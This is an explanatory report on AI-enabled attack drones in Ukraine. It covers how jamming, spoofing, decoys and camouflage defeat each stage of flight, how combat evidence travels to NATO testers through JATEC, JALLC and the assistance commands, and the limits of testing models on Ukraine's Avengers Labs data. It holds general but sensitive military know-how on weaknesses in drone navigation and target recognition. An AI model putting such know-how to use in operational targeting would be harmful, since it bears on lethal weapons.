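# Ukrainian battlefield evidence on defeating AI-enabled systems and its use in NATO testing

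## What makes a drone AI-enabled, and where can it be defeated?

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, cheap uncrewed aircraft have become one of the main ways the two armies find and hit each other. Pilots steered the early ones by radio, and both sides soon learned to disrupt the radio link. In response, Ukrainian and Russian engineers have built AI-enabled drones, in which onboard software does some of the navigation, target recognition or final steering that a pilot would otherwise do. Efforts to disrupt or protect a drone's signals are part of electronic warfare, which is the use of radio energy to detect, jam or spoof an enemy's systems, and the protection of one's own.

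NATO members are buying AI-enabled drones and defences against them, but are not fighting Russia themselves. They therefore have to test the equipment against an imitation of the Russian army, and the war in Ukraine is the largest source of evidence about what that imitation should include.

The word "autonomy" causes much of the confusion in this field. War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* defines it, in its simplest form, as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. By that definition, a drone can be autonomous in one task but not in another. For example, it might navigate on its own but still need a person to pick the target.

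### From launch to impact

The example in this section is an attack drone flying towards a vehicle 20 kilometres behind the front. The drone is a composite, since few real models carry every part described here.

The flight begins with the pilot sending commands by radio and steering by the video that comes back (hence "first-person-view", or FPV, drones). Jamming drowns the radio signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (July 2026) recounts how easily this worked against the commercial quadcopters of the war's first year, which all used a standard frequency. Within months, operators of the Chinese-made Mavic had new firmware that let them change frequency. A fibre-optic cable replaces the radio link and needs no AI, but its weight reduces the drone's range and explosive load.

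Further out, the drone needs its own position, which it gets from satellite navigation signals such as GPS. These signals are so faint at ground level that a modest jammer can drown them out, a loss engineers call GNSS denial. Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, such as a false satellite position. It can do more harm than jamming, because a jammed receiver usually reports that it has no position, and the autopilot can switch to something else, whereas a spoofed receiver keeps supplying a wrong position. Designers respond with protective equipment, including the multi-element antennas on Russia's Shahed, a one-way attack drone, which flies into its target.

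Inertial navigation estimates position from measured acceleration and rotation. It uses no outside signal that could be jammed, but its error grows during the flight. A sensor that misreads acceleration by a constant 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, puts the estimate off by half that figure times the square of the flight time, or 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten.

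A camera can correct the drift. Software matches the view below against stored images of the terrain to work out the drone's position. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drones that navigate this way for Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that the matching network has to work alongside some 35 other things, including flight controllers and pressure sensors (*Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*).

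A pilot or a program must next recognise the target in the picture. Estimates of how far away software can do this vary widely. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, interviewed Ukrainian officers and manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) and arrived at an average of 1 kilometre in combat and 2 kilometres in the best conditions. A Ukrainian manufacturer cited in Stepanenko's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Optics probably explain much of the gap. If a camera has 640 pixels across a 60-degree view, a vehicle six metres long covers about 11 pixels at 300 metres and 3 at a kilometre. One Ukrainian drone programmer told Euromaidan Press that detection quickly becomes unreliable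 once a target is a few pixels in size.

The last stage is terminal guidance, in which the drone steers itself through the last part of the flight, after the target has been chosen. At this stage the drone can lose its link to the pilot and still hit the target. But if the software locks on 1 kilometre from the target on a 20-kilometre flight, the pilot must hold the link for the first 19 kilometres, or the drone must navigate them alone. Stepanenko reports that the head of another Ukrainian manufacturer complained in the summer of 2024 that the Russians had put their jammers along the front line rather than beside the targets, so pilots struggled to keep the connection after launch.

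### Following pixels, recognising objects, choosing targets

Machine vision is software that finds, classifies or follows objects in camera images. The simplest terminal guidance only follows them. The pilot selects something on the screen, the software searches each new frame for the same patch of pixels, and the autopilot steers towards it. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares this to the focus tracking in a digital camera. Russia's Molniya, a foam-and-plywood aircraft that at first cost about $300, worked the same way, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (April 2026). Once the operator has locked on, the software follows a moving, high-contrast object, regardless of whether it is a tank or a tractor. The software can lose the object when a shadow or a line of trees changes the pixels. Stepanenko describes footage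 from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3, a more expensive Russian drone, locks onto an armoured vehicle and then veers into a pile of debris at the last moment.

To recognise a class of object, a drone needs a model trained on many labelled images. The model then marks objects in new images and gives each a label and a confidence score. A drone with such a model can keep tracking a truck that drives through shade, because it recognises the truck as a truck rather than matching a fixed pattern of light and dark. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law sells vision modules for roughly $70, told the Kyiv Independent that the modules had raised the share of drones hitting their targets in one brigade from 20% to 80%. CSIS reports a similar rise for drones that navigate themselves, from 10–20% to 70–80%. Azhnyuk's figures are preliminary and come from a seller, and those from CSIS rest on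 interviews, so they are better evidence that hit rates rose than of how much they rose. The classes are also broad. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study of Russian drones, told the Kyiv Independent that the software could tell a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

Pixel-following and object recognition do not by themselves let a drone choose a target without a pilot. The US Defense Department defines an "autonomous weapon system" as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In practice, that means adding a rule to the recogniser to attack when the score for an enemy vehicle passes some threshold. With a low threshold, the drone will attack tractors and friendly trucks, while a high one makes it fly past real targets. In pixel-following, a person has already decided that the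 object is a target.

### How much autonomy is in use in late 2026

Following and assisted navigation have become ordinary in the past two years. In 2024, by CSIS's count, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, in a year when its industry built nearly 2 million of all kinds. In June 2025 Stepanenko wrote that neither side used AI drones at scale. By April 2026, according to CSIS, every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya had basic machine vision. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets.

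*Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, September 2026) reports that both armies field drones that recognise targets, navigate and guide themselves, but that fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield. The Ukrainian news agency UNN similarly concluded that month, in *Без GPS і постійного зв'язку* ("Without GPS or a constant link"), that AI helps under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator. In October, Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, reported President Zelenskyy's warning that AI might lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

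Sources disagree on whether some drones already choose their own targets. Meduza says every drone still requires at least one human operator. CSIS considers it "likely" that Russia has fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, which carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and an Nvidia computer module. Ukraine's military intelligence published details of the V2U in June 2025. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) repeated its claims with the caution "if these reports are true".

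V2Us that the Ukrainians intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network. Those from October and November had no modem or other external link, so no pilot can have steered them in flight. That does not prove that software picked their targets, since a drone without a radio could also be flying to a place that someone chose before launch. The best evidence of software choosing targets is an incident in May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route, circled over a gathering of vehicles and civilians, and attacked. But V2Us recovered a month later still carried modems, so it is hard to rule out that an operator was involved.

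A newer case is consistent with the CSIS judgement. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) ("Development can no longer be stopped"), a Molniya hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three people, and analysis of the wreckage showed that an AI system had selected the target. If that is right, a version of this cheap airframe that could select its own targets was in use by July, although CSIS had described the airframe in April as needing an operator to lock on to the target. On the Ukrainian side, LB.ua describes the Bumblebee, a drone from Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, as able to work with or without a pilot. A senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry also told New Scientist, for *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test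 near Chasiv Yar in 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats that report as unconfirmed.

So a test that imitates the Russian threat in late 2026 needs many drones that finish an attack without a link, and at least a few that may never have had one.

### What jamming, spoofing and deception each attack

Jamming and spoofing act on a drone's receivers, whereas visual deception acts on its camera and the model that processes the images. Decoys, paint and camouflage nets can all cause a target to be misclassified. Machine-learning engineers call an input out of distribution when it is unlike the examples used to train the model, which makes the model's output less reliable. An enemy can create such inputs deliberately, but they can also result from the weather. Developers told Euromaidan Press that snow may be enough to cause errors in a model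 trained on too little winter footage.

| Stage of flight | What it depends on | What can defeat it | What automation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted flight | Radio control link | Jamming | Software can carry on after the link fails |
| Cruise by satellite | GPS and similar signals | Jamming, spoofing | Inertial or visual navigation can take over |
| Cruise without satellites | Motion sensors, camera, stored terrain images | Accumulated drift, cloud, snow, altered ground | Adds dependence on visibility and up-to-date images |
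| Target recognition | Camera and trained model | Decoys, paint, camouflage, distance | Adds errors that a pilot might not make |
| Terminal guidance | A continuous view of the target | Smoke, shadow, cover | Removes the need for a link in the last stretch |

Automation therefore moves a drone's weak point from its radio link to its camera and the software that interprets its images. In some respects this is worse for the defender. A single jammer can affect every radio-controlled drone within range, including its owner's, while a decoy protects only what is near it and works only on software that mistakes it for the real thing. It is also uncertain what would fool a V2U. CSIS writes that the drone's software responds to contrast, shape and motion and does not classify objects by meaning. A year earlier, Stepanenko reported that what appears to be the same aircraft does classify its targets.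 A warm, moving box might draw off a drone that doesn't classify objects, but fooling one that does might take a convincing copy of a truck.

### Tests, exercises and the imitation enemy

Armies that are not at war encounter only reproductions of these drones. Threat portrayal means reproducing an enemy's equipment, signals and behaviour in a test or exercise. The opposing force, or red team, consists of the people and equipment that play the enemy.

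A test measures how a system performs under set conditions. Engineers fix the jammer's power, the distance, the target and the light, fly the drone twenty times and count the hits, then change one condition and repeat. An exercise trains commanders and crews against an opposing force that may change its plan partway through, and no two runs are alike. Both can use the same jammer, but when a drone fails in an exercise, the cause may be a bad model or a tired crew, and usually too many conditions have varied to tell which. A test can separate these causes, but only for the conditions its designers included.

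Because of that last limit, a system can pass a test and then fail in use. Suppose an ally had tested a counter-drone jammer in the summer of 2025 against an accurate copy of the V2U as Ukraine then knew it, including its modem. The jammer would have passed by cutting the mobile link between the copy and its operator. By October the real aircraft had no modem, so the same jammer would have had no link to cut.

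Tests of allied drones can mislead if the target is too easy to see. The Kyiv Independent describes a trial in western Ukraine in which a V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed a parked civilian car and sent the pictures to a D4, a cheap attack drone, whose software had to find the car on its own. Light rain blurred the D4's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered and reached the car. Nobody had tried to hide the car, and on a dry day the result would have looked better but taught the engineers less. An officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that good pilots could spot, even though the developers had trained the software on footage of Russian tanks in the field.

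Flying more tests does not correct for a range that portrays the enemy poorly. A drone might hit 90% of vehicles in the open but 30% of those under camouflage nets. If engineers test it only against vehicles in the open, they will measure a hit rate of 90%, and more flights will only make them surer of that figure. If three-quarters of the enemy's vehicles are under nets, the hit rate in use will be 45% (a quarter of 90% plus three-quarters of 30%).

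## How does combat evidence travel from Ukraine to NATO?

To represent the Russian army accurately, a test range needs facts such as the share of vehicles under nets, or whether the latest V2U carries a modem. Ukrainian soldiers collect those facts, but most of the engineers who need them work in other countries and have never spoken to a Ukrainian brigade. Suppose a Ukrainian unit brings down a V2U in October 2025, opens it and finds no modem. That finding can reach the engineers in a report, through a person who saw the wreck, or as raw data, such as photographs of the circuit boards, the contents of the drone's memory and recordings of radio signals from the time.

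Reports, witnesses and raw data are useful to testers in different ways. One line in a report is enough for a tester to drop a test that relies on cutting the drone's mobile link. An officer who handled the wreck can also answer questions that the report's author did not think of. But an engineer who wants to measure how the drone's software responds to a decoy needs the software itself, or a great deal of video. Raw data is also much larger than a report, which fits in an email. A radio receiver that takes 20 million samples a second, at four bytes each, produces about 288 gigabytes an hour.

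Before combat evidence can reach NATO, someone in Ukraine has to record it in a usable form. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine signed a memorandum with the armed forces and Boryviter, a non-governmental military school, to introduce NATO's method for learning lessons. In that method, analysts look for the cause of an observation and propose a remedy, and the lesson counts as learned once the remedy works. The ministry agreed to train analysts, write a policy covering data from the strategic level down to the tactical, and share data on combat experience with partners. NATO's lessons-learned staff have also demonstrated their database to Ukrainian officers who were building a national one. If both sides record observations in the same way, NATO analysts should find Ukrainian entries easier to understand.

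### JATEC, the joint centre in Bydgoszcz

The newest route for combat evidence from Ukraine to NATO is through JATEC, the NATO-Ukraine Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland. NATO leaders endorsed the plan for the centre at their 2024 Washington summit. It opened on 17 February 2025 and, according to Ukrinform's *JATEC – first successes*, reached initial operational capability the same day. JATEC's *About the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre* describes it as the first joint NATO-Ukraine organisation in the NATO Command Structure. It reports to Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters responsible for changing how the alliance trains, equips itself and plans.

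JATEC's staff includes Ukrainian and allied civilians and military personnel. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The NATO–Ukraine Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre (JATEC)* stresses that the two sides have equal status there for the first time. That could matter a good deal in studying the V2U without a modem, because a Ukrainian officer on the staff may know whom to call about the wreck and can object if a draft study describes the July version of the aircraft as current.

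JATEC has five lines of effort: warfare development; command, control, communications and computing; people and education; civilian resilience, which NATO calls total defence; and interoperability. In its first year it held about 30 workshops and counted 160 internal and external "engagements". These figures measure activity, and JATEC doesn't say how many of its recommendations NATO adopted. Allied Command Transformation hired Ukrainian companies for research for the first time, and Ukrinform reported in February 2026 that JATEC was passing practical information from the battlefield to allied arms manufacturers. The centre also runs competitions for inventors and helps with the opposing force in NATO exercises.

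At a meeting of the NATO-Ukraine Council, Lieutenant General Yevhen Moisiuk, a Ukrainian deputy defence minister, set out the priorities for 2026, with training and innovation first (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *From training to AI*). Under analysis, he named AI that forecasts enemy actions, better navigation systems, and an electromagnetic operations project focused on electronic warfare. The electromagnetic project is the part of the programme most relevant to testing AI-enabled drones, but the ministry has disclosed little more than its name. It could produce recordings of Russian jamming that a test range can replay, or a study of tactics, which would be useful to testers in very different ways.

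It is unclear whether JATEC is fully working yet. In February 2026 its commander at the time, Brigadier General Wojciech Ozga, said in JATEC's *One Year Later* that it was "still in the building phase". JATEC expected to reach its next milestone, the "Mission Capability Level", in the summer of 2026. Colonel Valerii Vyshnivskyi, its director for programme implementation and senior Ukrainian representative, wanted it to reach "Full Operational Capability" by the end of June, before the NATO summit in Ankara. These may be two names for the same milestone. JATEC's 2026 news list, which runs to 9 July, includes the arrival of a new commander, Major General Christian-Brejner Ishøj, but no announcement that the centre had reached either milestone.

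The centre held its first conference in December 2026, in Warsaw. UNN's *НАТО та Україна визначили пріоритети військової співпраці на 2027 рік* (2026) ("NATO and Ukraine set priorities for military cooperation in 2027") reports that more than 160 people attended. According to Ukraine's General Staff, they came from 35 countries and included 25 Ukrainian experts, and the participants' conclusions will feed into JATEC's programme for 2027.

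### A shared database, still on paper

A study written in Bydgoszcz reaches the people on its distribution list. JATEC and its partners also want a shared store that Ukraine and NATO can both search, called the Lessons Learned Data Exploitation Platform. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine–NATO interoperability* describes the inaugural conference. Ukraine sent people from the General Staff, the Land Forces Command and the defence ministry, and Boryviter also took part. NATO entities came from Poland, Portugal, Canada, the Netherlands, the United States, the United Kingdom and Czechia.

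The platform is meant to combine the military experience of Ukraine and NATO in a single system. Working groups discussed what it should produce, how participants would exchange information and collect and share data, and which tools would analyse the data, which suggests that it was still being planned. The ministry's account is undated, and no later report of a working version seems to have appeared, so the V2U finding cannot be assumed to reach NATO this way.

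### JALLC and the portal

The Joint Analysis and Lessons Learned Centre (JALLC) in Lisbon runs NATO's lessons database, the NATO Lessons Learned Portal. According to Allied Command Transformation, the portal replaced an older database in 2013 and has two versions, one on the internet and one on the NATO Secret network. Users can search it, share documents and follow an observation through the lessons-learned process. The internet version offers accounts to NATO bodies, member nations, partners and academic organisations. JALLC's collection on Ukraine began on the secret version, and the public now has access to a limited edition.

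The most relevant product for testers is JALLC's annual report for the Joint Force Training Centre, which trains NATO forces. *Operational and Tactical Level Observations from Russia's war against Ukraine* (2025) draws on documents from NATO and its members, portal entries and open publications, according to its factsheet. It found that Russian electronic warfare had improved significantly in 2025. That finding is too general for testers to use in setting a jammer's power. The full report may be more specific, but readers need a security clearance to get it.

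The analysts collected material from November 2024 to October 2025 and published on 17 December. They could have included the V2Us with modems from June and July but could easily have missed those without modems, so a reader in December might have learned about an aircraft that Russia had already changed.

An analysis usually takes between six weeks and nine months (JALLC, 2026). If the unit's observation had reached Lisbon at the end of October 2025, the analysis would have come back between mid-December 2025 and the end of July 2026. To shorten the wait, JALLC planned to try out "Rapid Response Reports", which should take weeks, during 2026 and to review them at the end of the year.

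### The assistance commands

Two commands, the US Security Assistance Group–Ukraine (SAG-U) and NATO Security Assistance and Training for Ukraine (NSATU), work closer to the Ukrainian army because their main job is to help it. Their staffs jointly publish the *Weekly Ukraine Insights Bulletin*, and the 10 April 2026 issue gives a rare view of how this route works.

That issue contained two "smart cards" and three papers. The cards briefly summarise the roles, characteristics and components of the Geran-2 and Geran-3, Russia's Shahed-type drones. The papers cover ground robots, fuel supply under attack, and the defence industry. A smart card would suit the V2U because someone could update the line about its modem in an afternoon. A specialist from the US Army's Maneuver Center of Excellence, posted to SAG-U, wrote the paper on ground robots, so at least one Army school has its own person at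 SAG-U.

Readers can also submit a request for information, consult a dashboard of drones and counter-drone systems, and search the Ukrainian material with a large language model on Maven, a Pentagon data platform. The request form may be the most useful option for test engineers because they can ask specific questions, such as when the modem disappeared and on how many aircraft.

The difficulty is getting access to the evidence. The bulletin alternates between the Pentagon's unclassified network and its secret one, so a reader without access to the secret network misses every other issue. The dashboard and the search tool sit on US military sites. The smart cards are unclassified but controlled, and cleared for the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), NSATU and Ukraine. That clearance covers a German working at NSATU but not one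 at a national test range, who would presumably need someone to approve a further release. The bulletin gives the fuel paper's audience as "NSATO", a misprint that could mean either NSATU or NATO, which are very different audiences.

### No classified link

Much of the evidence testers most want is secret, because a recording of a Russian jammer can also reveal which Ukrainian signals it failed to stop. In Ukrinform's interview *JATEC's innovative solutions are already instrumental in taking out Russian drones* (18 February 2026), Vyshnivskyi said that Ukraine and NATO had no system for exchanging classified information. He expected the first pilot systems to work within the year and the matter to be settled by the end of it. The system would let Ukraine's defence ministry and General Staff share information securely with NATO in real time.

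The statement concerns NATO as an organisation. Individual allies can make their own arrangements with Kyiv, and people can still talk in a closed room, but NATO and Ukraine lacked a protected line for sending files routinely.

NATO also needs somewhere to store Ukraine's battlefield data. In November 2025 Tom Goffus, NATO's assistant secretary general for operations, hoped that a cloud for the data would be running in January 2026. In Defense One's *NATO has built a cloud for Ukraine’s classified battle data* (2025), Goffus explained that the equipment was ready but NATO had no policy for accrediting it as safe to use. NATO's security tools protect networks, and a cloud needs a different approach. Breaking Defense reported that NATO's communications agency had given Google a multi-million-dollar contract for a classified cloud, including AI services, for JATEC.

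The cloud had still not given Ukraine a classified connection when Vyshnivskyi was interviewed, after Goffus's January target. JATEC's supervisory board has since approved a further plan for the exchange system, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine said that a secure communications system between Ukraine and JATEC would follow in 2026. No public report up to early December appears to confirm that the pilot has begun, though it may be running unannounced. The General Staff's summary of the Warsaw conference does not mention it.

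### What reaches a test range

| Channel | Reports | People | Raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| JATEC | Studies and recommendations | Ukrainian staff, workshops | No confirmed classified link |
| Lessons Learned Data Exploitation Platform | Planned | Designers from both sides | Planned |
| JALLC and its portal | Annual reports and database entries, the fullest on the secret network | Conferences and training sessions | No sign of it in the published source list |
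| SAG-U and NSATU | Bulletins, smart cards, papers | Posted specialists, replies to requests | A drone dashboard, contents not public |

People also carry evidence outside these organisations. In September 2026, Ukrainian personnel with combat and training experience briefed Polish and German officers, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *NATO officers learn from Ukraine’s combat experience in unmanned systems, electronic warfare* (2026). This is probably the quickest way to pass on a change like the missing modem, if the instructor knows about it. An instructor who left the front in August 2025 would have unknowingly taught the older version.

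Even a prompt and accurate report may not affect how equipment is tested. JATEC's recommendations are for doctrine, planning and collective training, and JALLC's annual report goes to a training centre. Allied governments and manufacturers do most equipment testing, so someone in a national ministry or a company has to notice the finding and rewrite a test. None of the channels publishes a record of this step.

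Raw data can also stay in Ukraine, with the software sent there for testing. According to Ukraine's defence ministry, the country's forces received AI models in 2025 to test on real data, including for how accurately they identified targets. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine-NATO AI built to forecast Russia’s front-line drone attacks from past data*, reported in October that a joint model for predicting drone attacks had been through such a test and was ready for the army to connect. A second tool, which ranks artillery plans, was still in trials. An ally can learn from such a test how often a model was right without holding the footage, but would struggle to find out why the model was wrong. Avengers Labs, the ministry's platform for training AI models on labelled battlefield images, gives partners a closer look at the data.

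## What do Ukraine's bilateral data agreements let allies test?

An allied company that joins Avengers Labs trains its AI model on Ukrainian combat footage on the platform. It can take the improved model away, but not the footage. The agreements that Ukraine signed in 2026 therefore let allies test how well a drone's software recognises objects in real images of the war, but only in a place that Ukraine controls.

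### Inside Avengers Labs

The team behind DELTA, the Ukrainian army's battlefield management system, also built the platform, at the defence ministry's Center for Innovation and Development of Defence Technologies. Most of the platform's data comes from DELTA, which gathers drone video and target reports. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the core is a dataset of 5 million frames with labels for tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets, including Shaheds and reconnaissance drones. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* adds that the data comes from thousands of daylight cameras and infrared sensors.

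The ministry doesn't say how the centre's staff chose the 5 million frames, so it's unclear how much of the war they cover. Consecutive frames from a camera recording 25 a second would amount to about 56 hours of video. If the staff kept one frame for every ten seconds, they would span nearly 14,000 hours. The difference matters for testing because a model learns more from pictures of many different tanks than from repeated pictures of the same one.

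The ministry itself uses a detector trained on the dataset to process more than 100,000 drone video streams a month in DELTA. By the ministry's count, the detector finds 70% of enemy targets in real time, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions under which it was measured. By September 2026 more than 30 Ukrainian companies were using the platform, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform*, and three of the resulting products were in use on the battlefield.

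Ukraine announced on 12 March 2026 that it would open its battlefield data to allies. Reuters reported in *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) that foreign governments and companies had been asking for the data, which they needed to train models to recognise how people and machines look and behave in battle. The government approved the scheme as an "experimental project", according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Unveils AI Platform for Training Unmanned Systems With Real-World Battlefield Data*. Cabinet Resolution No. 310, adopted that month, contains the full terms.

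The eligibility rules, as the ministry summarizes them, mostly exclude companies with links to Russia. A company is ineligible if its owners or managers have ties to Russia, or if it owns a business there, is under Ukrainian or international sanctions, or is located or operates in occupied territory. The summary lists no requirements about the purpose or performance of a company's model. Companies apply online, the ministry checks them, and those already admitted have signed licensing agreements.

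Companies with access work in what the ministry calls a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine also anonymises the data and delays its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. The ministry has not said how long the delay is. Russia removed the V2U's modem within about three months, so a delay that long could leave a model training on data about equipment Russia had already changed.

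Avengers Labs is separate from the Brave1 Dataroom, another Ukrainian service that lets companies train AI on battlefield data. Brave1 is the Ukrainian government's programme for defence technology firms. According to UNITED24 Media, the Dataroom has a particular focus on countering Shahed-type drones, and Avengers Labs is a platform for both Ukrainian and foreign developers. A firm training an interceptor drone to spot a Shahed against the sky might use either, but the British and Danish governments have announced access only to Avengers Labs.

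### Who has signed what

Britain arranged to receive front-line data before the platform opened to foreigners. In June 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, and President Zelenskyy made a manufacturing agreement to feed technology data from the front into British production lines so that companies could design and build drones faster (ASDNews' *Front Line Drone Technology to Fuel UK* (2025)).

Germany reached its agreement with Ukraine in April 2026. At the end of that month, Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) wrote in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* that Ukraine had long-term partnerships with both Germany and Britain to develop drones and counter-drone technology. German companies do not seem to have entered Avengers Labs before Britain, since the Ukrainian ministry still called Britain the platform's first international partner in September, but they may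 have received data in some other form. According to Livingstone, Ukraine had previously shared combat data with allies for training AI but had never let a foreign country use the platform itself.

The United States and Ukraine followed in July with a statement of intent, which reportedly covers drones but not data. American testers could still learn a good deal from a Ukrainian drone on their own test range, but they would get no labelled images from it.

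Zelenskyy and Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, signed the British agreement in Kyiv on 24 August 2026. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* sets out plans for cooperation between governments, companies and researchers, starting with pilot projects. It also promises "joint assurance", which normally means working together to gather evidence that a system works as intended and fails only in ways its users can accept. This is the closest either government comes to a commitment on testing, and the declaration is not legally binding. The leaders expected further arrangements within a few months.

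In return, Britain offered Ukraine help from its own universities, researchers and technology companies. Three British start-ups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, were already running pilot projects. A defence source told Janes that Britain was considering using the data for "decision support and target identification functions" (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

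On 25 September, Britain's defence ministry invited companies to compete for up to 12 places on the platform, with its Rapid AI Delivery Task Force running the selection. According to *Велика Британія першою серед партнерів долучається до Avengers Labs* ("Britain is the first partner to join Avengers Labs"), in the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, proposals must meet the requirements of both defence ministries, and the winners get access only after Ukraine has completed its export-control checks. The priority is AI for swarms, and the first competition asks for models that help drones work with limited human contact or satellite navigation. DroneXL (2026) had written in August that Britain was signing for the full archive, but the September terms are narrower, since the companies see delayed data and keep none of it.

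Denmark joined in November. The two defence ministers signed a letter of intent on AI and data, and the Danish Defence AI Centre signed a separate agreement on access to Avengers Labs. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026), Denmark can train its own models and use the results in defence products, and the two countries plan a working group to coordinate. The Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026) ("The armed forces are to train AI on Ukrainian war data") reports that the models should serve both countries' forces. The Danish ministry had not said what military tasks the models would perform, or when.

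### Testing a model without holding the pictures

All of these announcements present the platform as a place to test models as well as train them. British companies may "train and test" their systems, according to The Record's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026), and the Ukrainian ministry tells partners that they can "evaluate" theirs. This is very useful to a company improving its own product, but independent testing is harder. For example, a Danish engineer who had no part in building a model, but has to tell the Danish army whether it can find Russian vehicles, would need pictures the model has never seen, access to its mistakes, trustworthy labels, and a way for someone else to repeat the test.

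Developers usually set aside part of a dataset, train the model on the rest and then test it on the part they set aside. This easily goes wrong with video, because frames from the same clip can be nearly identical. If the centre has kept 12 frames from a two-minute clip of one tank, and a program gives each frame a one-in-ten chance of going into the test set, then for any frame that goes there, the chance that none of the other 11 is in the training set is one in 100 billion. The model will almost certainly have trained on the same tank in the same field, and a good score may show only that it has memorised the field.

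Testers avoid this by assigning whole clips, or better, whole months or sectors of the front, to either the training set or the test set. A model trained on footage up to June and tested on footage from July is tested on new places and perhaps new Russian equipment. But testers can only split the footage by month or sector if it is still labelled with a date and place, which Ukraine may remove during anonymisation.

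A developer that can take the test many times may also get a misleadingly high score. Suppose a company submits 100 versions of a model to a test set of 400 pictures, and each version would find 80% of targets in the long run. Chance alone would typically move each score by about 2 percentage points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 400). If the versions' errors were independent, the luckiest would score around 85%, and the company could report that score in good faith. The usual remedy is a sealed test set that the developer can use only once or twice. Ukraine's centre is well placed to keep one, but it also runs the platform and wants partners to join, so a Danish buyer might prefer someone else to score the models. Neither Ukraine nor its partners has announced who chooses the test pictures or whether a sealed set exists.

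Two models can both score 80% and perform very differently. One might find 80% of vehicles at every distance, while the other finds 95% of those nearby and 35% of those far away, which also gives 80% if three-quarters of the test pictures were taken close up. The engineer can tell them apart with a table of results by distance, which the centre could supply without releasing any frames. Finding out why the second model misses distant vehicles is harder, because someone has to look at the pictures to see whether the vehicles are blurred, too small in the picture or half hidden by trees.

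The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says partners have no "direct access" to the dataset. This could mean that they can view a missed frame on a screen in the secure environment but not copy it, or that they can't see it at all. The difference matters to testers because if Danish engineers can't view the frame, a Ukrainian analyst will have to do it for them, and the test's independence will depend on that analyst.

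The ministry's published list of targets has no entry for decoys, though the full list of labels may well be longer. Ukrainian operators often learn afterwards that they hit a decoy, but if nobody corrects the label, the test can reward the wrong model. If 100 of 1,000 frames labelled "tank" show inflatable tanks, a model that mistakes every inflatable for a tank can score 100%, while one that finds every real tank and ignores every inflatable will score 90%, so a buyer would choose the model that Russian decoys can fool.

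Engineers also cannot tell from a label such as "tank" whether a drone missed because the software lost the target, a jammer cut the video, or the pilot made a mistake. DELTA gathers target reports as well as video, so Ukraine may be able to connect a frame to what happened next, but Ukraine has not said whether partners can use that connection. Without it, partners can measure recognition but have to guess how often it leads to a hit.

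The centre keeps adding new data, which Militarnyi's *Ukraine Permits Partners to Develop AI Based on Its Own Data* lists among the platform's attractions. This helps with training but makes test results harder to repeat. If a model scores 80% in October and 74% in January, the cause may be new Russian camouflage or simply darker pictures in the January set. To tell which, the centre has to keep the October test set unchanged and run the model on both sets.

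The centre would publish a digital fingerprint of the set, a short number computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. An outsider could then check, without seeing the set, that it had not changed. Repeating the test still requires Ukraine's permission. Under the British declaration, the two countries will extend the partnership's outputs to trusted allies "by mutual agreement", so a NATO test range would presumably need both countries' consent to repeat a British result.

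### What labelled frames cannot test

Even a perfect set of images would let allies test only part of a drone's flight. The British competition is for drones that keep working when communications or satellite navigation fail. A company can use Avengers Labs to develop the recognition software that takes over from the pilot. But it needs a range with a jammer to find out whether the drone's antenna rejects jamming, because the published descriptions of the Avengers Labs data mention cameras, infrared sensors and object detections, but no recordings of radio signals.

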